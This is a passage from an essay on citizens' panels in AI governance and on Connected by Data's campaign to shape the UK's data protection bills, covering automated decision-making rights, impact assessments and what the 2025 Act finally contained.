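The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). A lottery produces a group that resembles the public, but once its members have studied the subject, they hold views that the public does not share and has had no chance to form. If a government acted on those views, everyone else would have to defer blindly to strangers they had not elected and could not remove. A longer or better-run panel would not solve this problem, because its members resemble the public less as they learn more.

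The panel members compared themselves to jurors, whom society already trusts with serious decisions. But a panel on AI governance would help write the rules, whereas a jury decides one case under laws that other people made, and a higher court can correct its decision.

Lafont accepts that panels can inform and challenge public debate, and the campaign asks for little more than that. Connected by Data describes the members of such a panel as people who would influence policymakers but not necessarily make the decisions.

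That avoids Lafont's objection that a panel with power lacks a mandate, but a panel without power is easy to ignore. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a paper on public agencies in the United States, cites a survey of more than 80 papers, which found that most participatory AI projects only consulted people. It also discusses the complaint that participation lacks "teeth", and argues that institutions reduce participation to a method that fits their own procedures.

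Tennison and Davies reply that scale is the wrong aim, because most decisions about AI depend on where people use it. Residents may accept police using software to send patrols to streets with many burglaries, but object if police use it to stop and search more people in neighbourhoods with large ethnic minority communities. People may accept a chatbot's help with a broadband fault but object to one replacing mental health care. Tennison and Davies want unions, school governing boards, patient associations and community groups to hold these discussions.

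This is a good answer to Lafont. In a school or workplace, many of the people affected can take part themselves or choose representatives they know. It also helps with the lack of enforcement power, since a union can keep pressing an employer that has stopped listening. But it does little to defend the 2023 panel, whose first recommendation was a global body, and a school governing board can't decide what safeguards a frontier model should have.

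The campaign has also worked on global deliberation. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, by Davies, drew on interviews and workshops from mid-2024 to set out options for involving citizens from around the world in AI governance, chiefly through a global citizens' assembly. Before the 2025 Paris summit, DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, objected that no global public authority with powers of enforcement exists. The paper behind this objection, Verhulst and Chwalisz's *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, favours local and regional assemblies. Their argument is close to Tennison and Davies's. The campaign nonetheless went on to help ISWE, which promotes global assemblies, plan fundraising for one on AI.

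### Praise, invitations and decisions

The panel was well received. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the trade body techUK, told members that theirs was the most important AI event of the week for him, though he added that some of their points were already part of the debate. Two members opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit that December. In March 2024 the panel, the campaign, the Alan Turing Institute and DSIT shared a session at the AI UK conference, *Nothing About Us Without Us* (2024). Members kept meeting monthly on Zoom, although nobody had planned this, and by the time of Connected by Data's *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin 7* the campaign was looking for sponsors to keep the meetings going.

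These were invitations and compliments, and the campaign's bulletins and latest annual report mention no law, budget or policy that changed because of the seven recommendations. The campaign would have every reason to publicise such a change. The AI Fringe report notes that the government's response to its AI white paper consultation reflected some issues raised at the Fringe, such as bias, privacy and skills. However, many other people were raising the same issues.

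The People's Panel led to further work. Public Voices in AI, a research programme that ran from April 2024 to March 2025, commissioned the campaign to run a six-member advisory panel. According to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, the organisers chose volunteers who had already taken part in public engagement on AI, rather than a fresh sample of the public. The members met on Zoom and in November 2024 commented on early designs from DSIT's plans for a digital centre of government. The campaign does not report what officials changed afterwards. Oman records one result from outside the campaign: on the panel's advice, the researchers published their evidence review as an online comic as well as a report.

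On 6 October 2025 the campaign and Participation AI launched principles for public participation when governments buy AI, at a fringe event of the Open Government Partnership's summit in Spain. Connected by Data's *Upcoming and previous events* explains that the principles focus on procurement because governments often make the important decisions while buying a system, in private and without the communities it will affect. Before the launch, a draft was presented to a network of officials from more than ten countries. The campaign's annual report for 2025–26 covers the launch but names no government that has bought a system under the principles.

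The strongest evidence that deliberation changed a decision comes from schools. In autumn 2025, over 1,000 students in 23 settings discussed generative AI using the campaign's "Workshop in a Box" for teachers, which the Department for Education part-funded. Connected by Data says the results directly shaped the safety standards for generative AI products that the department published in January 2026, and quotes an official, Fay Skevington, who says the same. Her statement gives the claim some support, but it appears in the campaign's own report, which does not identify the clauses that changed.

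Two projects by other organisations had similar results. The government team that built the consultation tool accepted every recommendation that Nesta's participants made to it, including one to test alternatives to the OpenAI model it was using. In Cambridgeshire, Hopkins Van Mil and ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, worked with about 100 residents. The residents helped set the criteria for choosing research projects on AI in local government, according to ai@cam's *Building AI for public services like public infrastructure* (2026).

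In all three cases, an organisation with a decision still to make had asked the public a fairly narrow question. The People's Panel had no such client. Having one seems to have mattered more than choosing members by lottery, since the school discussions did not depend on a national lottery. The three projects may also have succeeded partly because their sponsors were already willing to listen.

### Why officials hesitate

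*Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), published by Connected by Data on 2 December, examines how government departments come to consult the public. Judith Townend, a fellow of the campaign, interviewed eight civil servants and participation practitioners about decisions on data and technology in education and justice. She used a version of "story completion", in which a researcher gives the opening of an invented situation and the interviewee continues it. Starting with an imaginary department made it easier for officials to be candid about real ones.

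Most of them described a risk-averse culture in which colleagues feared the consequences of opening their work to the public and the media. They also said that senior leaders had to set aside money and time, but that a budget achieved little without a more supportive attitude in the department. They saw an opportunity in the government's push for AI, because well-designed public engagement on AI could make the practice more widely accepted in the civil service.

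Eight interviews are too few to establish how common these views are. All eight interviewees had worked on public participation in central government, so the sample leaves out officials who considered it and decided against it, who would be the best people to ask about obstacles. One of Townend's recommendations is to bring in participation specialists, a service that Connected by Data sells. She studied why departments engage the public, so the interviews do not show whether engagement led to better decisions. She recommends independent evaluations to find out which methods work best.

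After the 2023 panel, Connected by Data suggested that people who doubt the public's ability to understand AI are often those who would have to give up some power. Townend's findings complicate that explanation, because her interviewees mostly described more ordinary problems, namely bad headlines, short deadlines and no budget. If they are right, a nervous official needs money and a senior colleague's backing more than further evidence that the public can understand AI. But the interviewees were describing their own colleagues, and may have judged their motives too kindly.

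## What the campaign asked of UK data law, and what Parliament did

Britain has no general law on AI, and it may not get one soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported in December that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. People whose job or loan applications are rejected by software must therefore rely largely on data protection and equality law. Parliament spent three years rewriting data protection law, and Connected by Data tried to use the opportunity to win rights for everyone affected by a use of data.

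### Two bills and an Act

Both bills amended the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. The Conservative government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill on 18 July 2022. An opposition MP recalled in Street Guide's *Parliamentary Debate* that the bill was "such a mess" that it never reached second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles. Ministers replaced it in March 2023 with a "No. 2" version, which a committee of MPs examined that May.

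In November 2023, on the last possible day before the bill's next Commons stage, the government tabled 240 amendments. One would have given the Department for Work and Pensions access to data about benefit claimants' bank accounts. Labour tried to send the bill back to committee and lost by 275 votes to 209. The bill fell because it was still in the Lords when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

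The new Labour government introduced its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, in October 2024. The two Houses spent much of the following spring arguing over AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and the bill became law on 19 June 2025.

Connected by Data began its campaign with a workshop for over thirty civil society organisations in September 2022. That December it held an event in Parliament, hosted by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who later argued for several of the same changes. The organisation says in *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* that it also brought together the Data and AI Civil Society Network, briefed MPs and peers, and drafted amendments to the first bill.

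The parliamentary record partly supports this. Tennison gave oral evidence to the committee in May 2023, and a few days later two opposition MPs named the campaign when using its arguments (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

### Five requests

Tennison set out the campaign's requests in her written evidence to that committee, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No.2) Bill* (2023). Most of them were already in her briefing on the first version of the bill, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2022).

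She wanted the rights around automated decision-making, where software decides with little or no human involvement, to belong to decision subjects, even those whose own data was not used in the decision. This request follows from Viljoen's relational theory.

Two more requests concerned the *data protection impact assessment*, the written assessment of risks that an organisation must make before using personal data in a high-risk way. In 2020 a flawed assessment helped a campaigner, Ed Bridges, win his case against South Wales Police. The Court of Appeal found that the force had not properly assessed what its facial recognition cameras meant for people's right to privacy. The Conservative bill replaced the assessment with a slimmer one. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *Connected Conversation*, noted that organisations would only have to summarise the purposes of the processing, although most respondents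 to the government's own consultation had found the existing assessments helpful.

The bill also deleted a duty to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". Tennison wanted to restore it, remove "where appropriate" and extend the duty to anyone the processing was likely to affect. She argued that consultation matters most where people cannot refuse, as with an employer or a public service. The difficulty is cost, because the campaign had recognised at its own workshop that small organisations could not afford large deliberative exercises. Without "where appropriate", they would have less room to decide that a particular case does not need one.

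She also asked for organisations to publish their assessments, with commercial and security details removed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, already recommends this, but very few organisations do it. Publication would let journalists and unions check what an organisation knew before something went wrong. It might also make the assessments worse, because authors who expect hostile readers may record fewer doubts, a risk Tennison does not discuss.

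The fourth request was a public interest test. Tennison wanted organisations that rely on their "legitimate interests" to weigh the public interest as well as the individual's. The public interest could count in favour of using data, as in health research, or against it, if the use would worsen inequality or harm the environment. The test would leave a company to judge what is good for society when it has a stake in the answer. People at the workshop had made the same complaint about the existing test, saying that organisations were "hardly independent arbiters".

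Finally, Tennison supported letting bodies such as unions and consumer groups complain about a misuse of data without a named complainant. The EU regulation allows countries to permit this, but Britain had chosen not to. At present a body can act only for people who have authorised it, which is little help when no single customer can see the harm, as with unfair insurance pricing. One objection is that a campaign group could take up a company's and the regulator's time over a practice that the people concerned do not mind.

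### The candidate who never gave her health data

Tennison's most useful example is about recruitment. A profiling company collects mental health data from volunteers and uses it to build a model that predicts mental health conditions from social media feeds. From these predictions, it estimates how much time people will take off work. A recruitment agency runs the model on its candidates, without ever using their own health records, and rejects those likely to be away a lot.

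The volunteers are data subjects, so they can ask the profiling company for a copy of their data, but nobody has made a decision about them. The rejected candidate is also a data subject, because the agency has processed her name and her feed. Stephanie Peacock, the Labour MP who put the example to the committee, said such a candidate "would not have the right to the same safeguards" as a data subject. This was too sweeping, because under the bill the candidate could already learn about the decision, argue her case, ask for a human to step in and contest the result if the agency had left the decision entirely to software.

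She might, however, lack the stronger protection for "special categories" of personal data, which include health data. The bill banned fully automated decisions based on such data unless the organisation had explicit consent or met narrow legal conditions. If only the data the agency fed into the model about her counts, the ban doesn't protect her, because a social media feed is not a health record. Tennison proposed adding a phrase so that the ban would cover special category data "whether relating to the decision subject or otherwise". The volunteers' records would then count too, if a court accepted that a decision is "based on" the data used to train the model.

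The candidate may not need the added phrase, because a prediction that a named person has depression is arguably health data about her, even if it is wrong. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that data can belong to a special category because of what it reveals indirectly, as when a spouse's name reveals someone's sexuality. British courts do not have to follow that ruling, and the argument is harder to make if the agency receives only a forecast of days absent. Still, the example is a much stronger argument for the added phrase than for the new term "decision subject", which would barely help this candidate by itself.

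The term "decision subject" matters more for people about whom nobody holds any data. Peacock gave the example of a council that uses data about some residents to decide which roads to grit. The decision also affects neighbours and visitors, who have no rights as data subjects. But her amendment defined a decision subject as "an identifiable individual", so it would have excluded most of them too. Tennison's definition, "living individuals for whom a decision is a significant decision", did not require anyone to be identifiable, but it did require a legal or similarly serious effect, and an icy road would not usually qualify. An organisation also cannot easily notify people it cannot identify without collecting more data about them, which data protection law is meant to limit.

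The minister, Sir John Whittingdale, answered Peacock that decision subjects were already a "sub-group of data subjects" (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2023). That was right for the job candidate. When another MP pressed him, he added that anybody affected by a decision based on someone else's data was also a data subject. This is hard to reconcile with the legal definition, under which the data must relate to the person. Courts sometimes use ministers' statements to interpret an unclear Act, but this bill never became an Act, so his assurance is of little use. Peacock pressed her amendment to a vote and lost.

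### The ministers' case

The Conservatives argued that the rules made small firms do paperwork that protected nobody. Julia Lopez, then the data minister, told MPs in April 2023 that businesses without time or staff to spare had to follow some of the same rules as "a billion-dollar technology company". She wanted to require record-keeping and risk assessments only for high-risk processing (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, 2023). The regulator, the ICO, accepted much of this argument. It supported the risk-based approach but asked for more detail in the bill on what "high risk" meant (ICO, 2023). Labour tried to add a definition, but lost the vote in November by 275 to 198.

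In another vote that day, MPs refused to extend the protections to partly automated decisions, according to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. The government argued that existing safeguards were enough because these decisions already had meaningful human involvement.

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister in charge of Labour's new bill in the Lords, said in November 2024 that the government had removed earlier measures "watering down the accountability framework". But she kept the plan to allow more automated decisions. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024) she argued that unclear rules had led organisations to add a token human to the process, and that the bill would stop this by requiring human involvement to be meaningful. The clearer rule helps anyone facing a fully automated decision, but it does not address the campaign's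 complaint that the bill also allowed many more such decisions.

### Were the savings real, and was trade with the EU at risk?

Tennison told MPs that the No. 2 Bill's benefits to business were "minimal". Lopez expected micro and small businesses to save nearly £90 million a year. Britain had about 5.5 million of them, so the average saving would have been around £16 a year. A large part of the estimated savings across all businesses came from refusing more requests by people to see their own data, which would have left some customers and employees worse off.

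The larger totals that ministers quoted came mostly from measures other than looser data protection. Connected by Data reported from the Lords that by December 2023 the estimated benefit of the Conservative bill had doubled to £10.6 billion over ten years. The UK Government's *Overview of expected impact of changes to the DPDI Bill* names powers to use data against fraud and a national map of underground pipes and cables as the two most substantial late additions. Labour forecast £10 billion over ten years for its own bill. By Jones's figures, the map would bring in more than £400 million a year and digital identity services £4.3 billion over the decade, together over £8 billion of Labour's total. Tennison was therefore broadly right about the savings from looser data protection, though not about everything in the bills.

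Her prediction that firms trading with the EU would have to follow two sets of rules was weaker. In a foreword to the Social Market Foundation's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill March 2024* (2024), Clement-Jones also warned of greater complexity. Lopez answered similar worries by saying that a small business that complied with the existing rules would still comply under the new ones. If so, a firm could ignore most of the changes, but would then save nothing. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, pointed out that small firms would need retraining after even modest changes.

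The bigger danger was losing *data adequacy*, the European Commission's finding that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely from the EU. Tennison cited an estimate that losing it would cost Britain £1 billion to £1.6 billion. She conceded that the bill might pose no immediate threat, but thought it would make adequacy depend on politics and on how ministers used their new powers. The Open Rights Group repeated the estimate for Labour's bill and warned that someone could challenge an adequacy decision in the EU's courts.

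In December 2025, after the new Act became law, the Commission renewed adequacy for six years. The worst fears about Labour's bill have not come true, although a court challenge is still possible. The renewal is weaker evidence about Tennison's warning, which concerned a bill that never passed. Jones told peers that her government had changed proposals that "were of concern to the EU", so some of the risk was probably real.

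### Amendment 109

The campaign's best chance of getting its requests on impact assessments into law came in December 2024, when Clement-Jones spoke to Amendment 109 in the Lords committee. The amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, would have required organisations to assess risks to the public interest, "including to equality and the environment". It would also have deleted "where appropriate", so that organisations had to consult "people affected by the intended processing" in every case.

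Clement-Jones told peers that organisations would also have to publish their assessments. The text only added the results and the nature of the consultation to the information that organisations must give data subjects. A neighbour or visitor whose data the organisation did not hold would have had a right to be consulted but not to be told the outcome.

Much of the amendment closely resembles Tennison's 2023 proposals, and both delete the same two words. But the list of amendments does not include the drafter's name, and others wanted similar changes. For the previous bill, the Open Data Institute, Tennison's former employer, had backed amendments on publication, wider consultation and harms to groups.

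In a short reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), Jones shared Clement-Jones's concerns about the Conservative bill and was glad that her own bill left out that bill's cuts to impact assessments. She said existing law already required an assessment where there was a high risk to people's rights, including a risk of discrimination. The government did not want to add "even more rigorous requirements", such as considering environmental impacts. She answered the part of the amendment that was easiest to refuse, and said nothing specific about consultation or publication.

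Clement-Jones did not move the amendment, so the committee never decided on it. This is common in committee, where peers often table amendments to get an answer from the minister. In the same debate, he named Connected by Data as one of nine organisations that opposed the bill's changes to automated decision-making.

Jones had been more ambitious in opposition. In 2024 she and Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to the Conservative bill, recorded by the UK Parliament, that would have required ministers to act within three months on the representation of data subjects, the power that allows complaints without a named complainant. Her own bill contained no such deadline. Another amendment from that spring, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), would have made ministers consult data subjects or their representatives, such as unions, at least every two years, but it was lost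 when the bill fell.

### What became law

| Request | Position under the 2025 Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rights for decision subjects | Rights over automated decisions still belong to data subjects | Rejected |
| Consultation of everyone affected | Organisations must still seek data subjects' views "where appropriate" | Old duty preserved, wider duty rejected |
| Publication of impact assessments | No general duty to publish | Rejected |
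| Public interest test | No general test for organisations, but limits on the new lawful grounds that ministers can add | Mostly rejected |
| Complaints without a named complainant | A body still needs authority from a data subject | Rejected |

Both bills created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime. An organisation using personal data for one of these purposes need not weigh its interests against the individual's. Tennison wanted ministers to consider the public interest before adding to the list. Labour restricted additions to purposes that serve public interest objectives already named in the UK GDPR, which partly met her concern. The Act also requires the regulator to have regard to "matters of general public interest", but that wording was already in the Conservative bill when she gave evidence.

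The campaign did better at stopping cuts to existing protections. Full impact assessments survived, and so did the limits on when an organisation can refuse someone's request to see their data, which the Conservatives had wanted to loosen. Connected by Data and many other groups had opposed both changes. Labour also had its own reasons for rejecting them, including the EU's concerns and Jones's view that small firms would have struggled with the undefined term "high-risk processing". No public record shows how much difference the campaign made.

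The campaign lost more on automated decisions than the table suggests. The old law banned fully automated decisions with serious effects unless the organisation had explicit consent, needed the decision for a contract or had specific legal authority. The Act allows most of these decisions as long as the organisation provides the safeguards, and keeps the stricter rule mainly for special category data. An agency that screens candidates by software therefore has much more reason than in 2023 to argue that a forecast of sick days is not health data.
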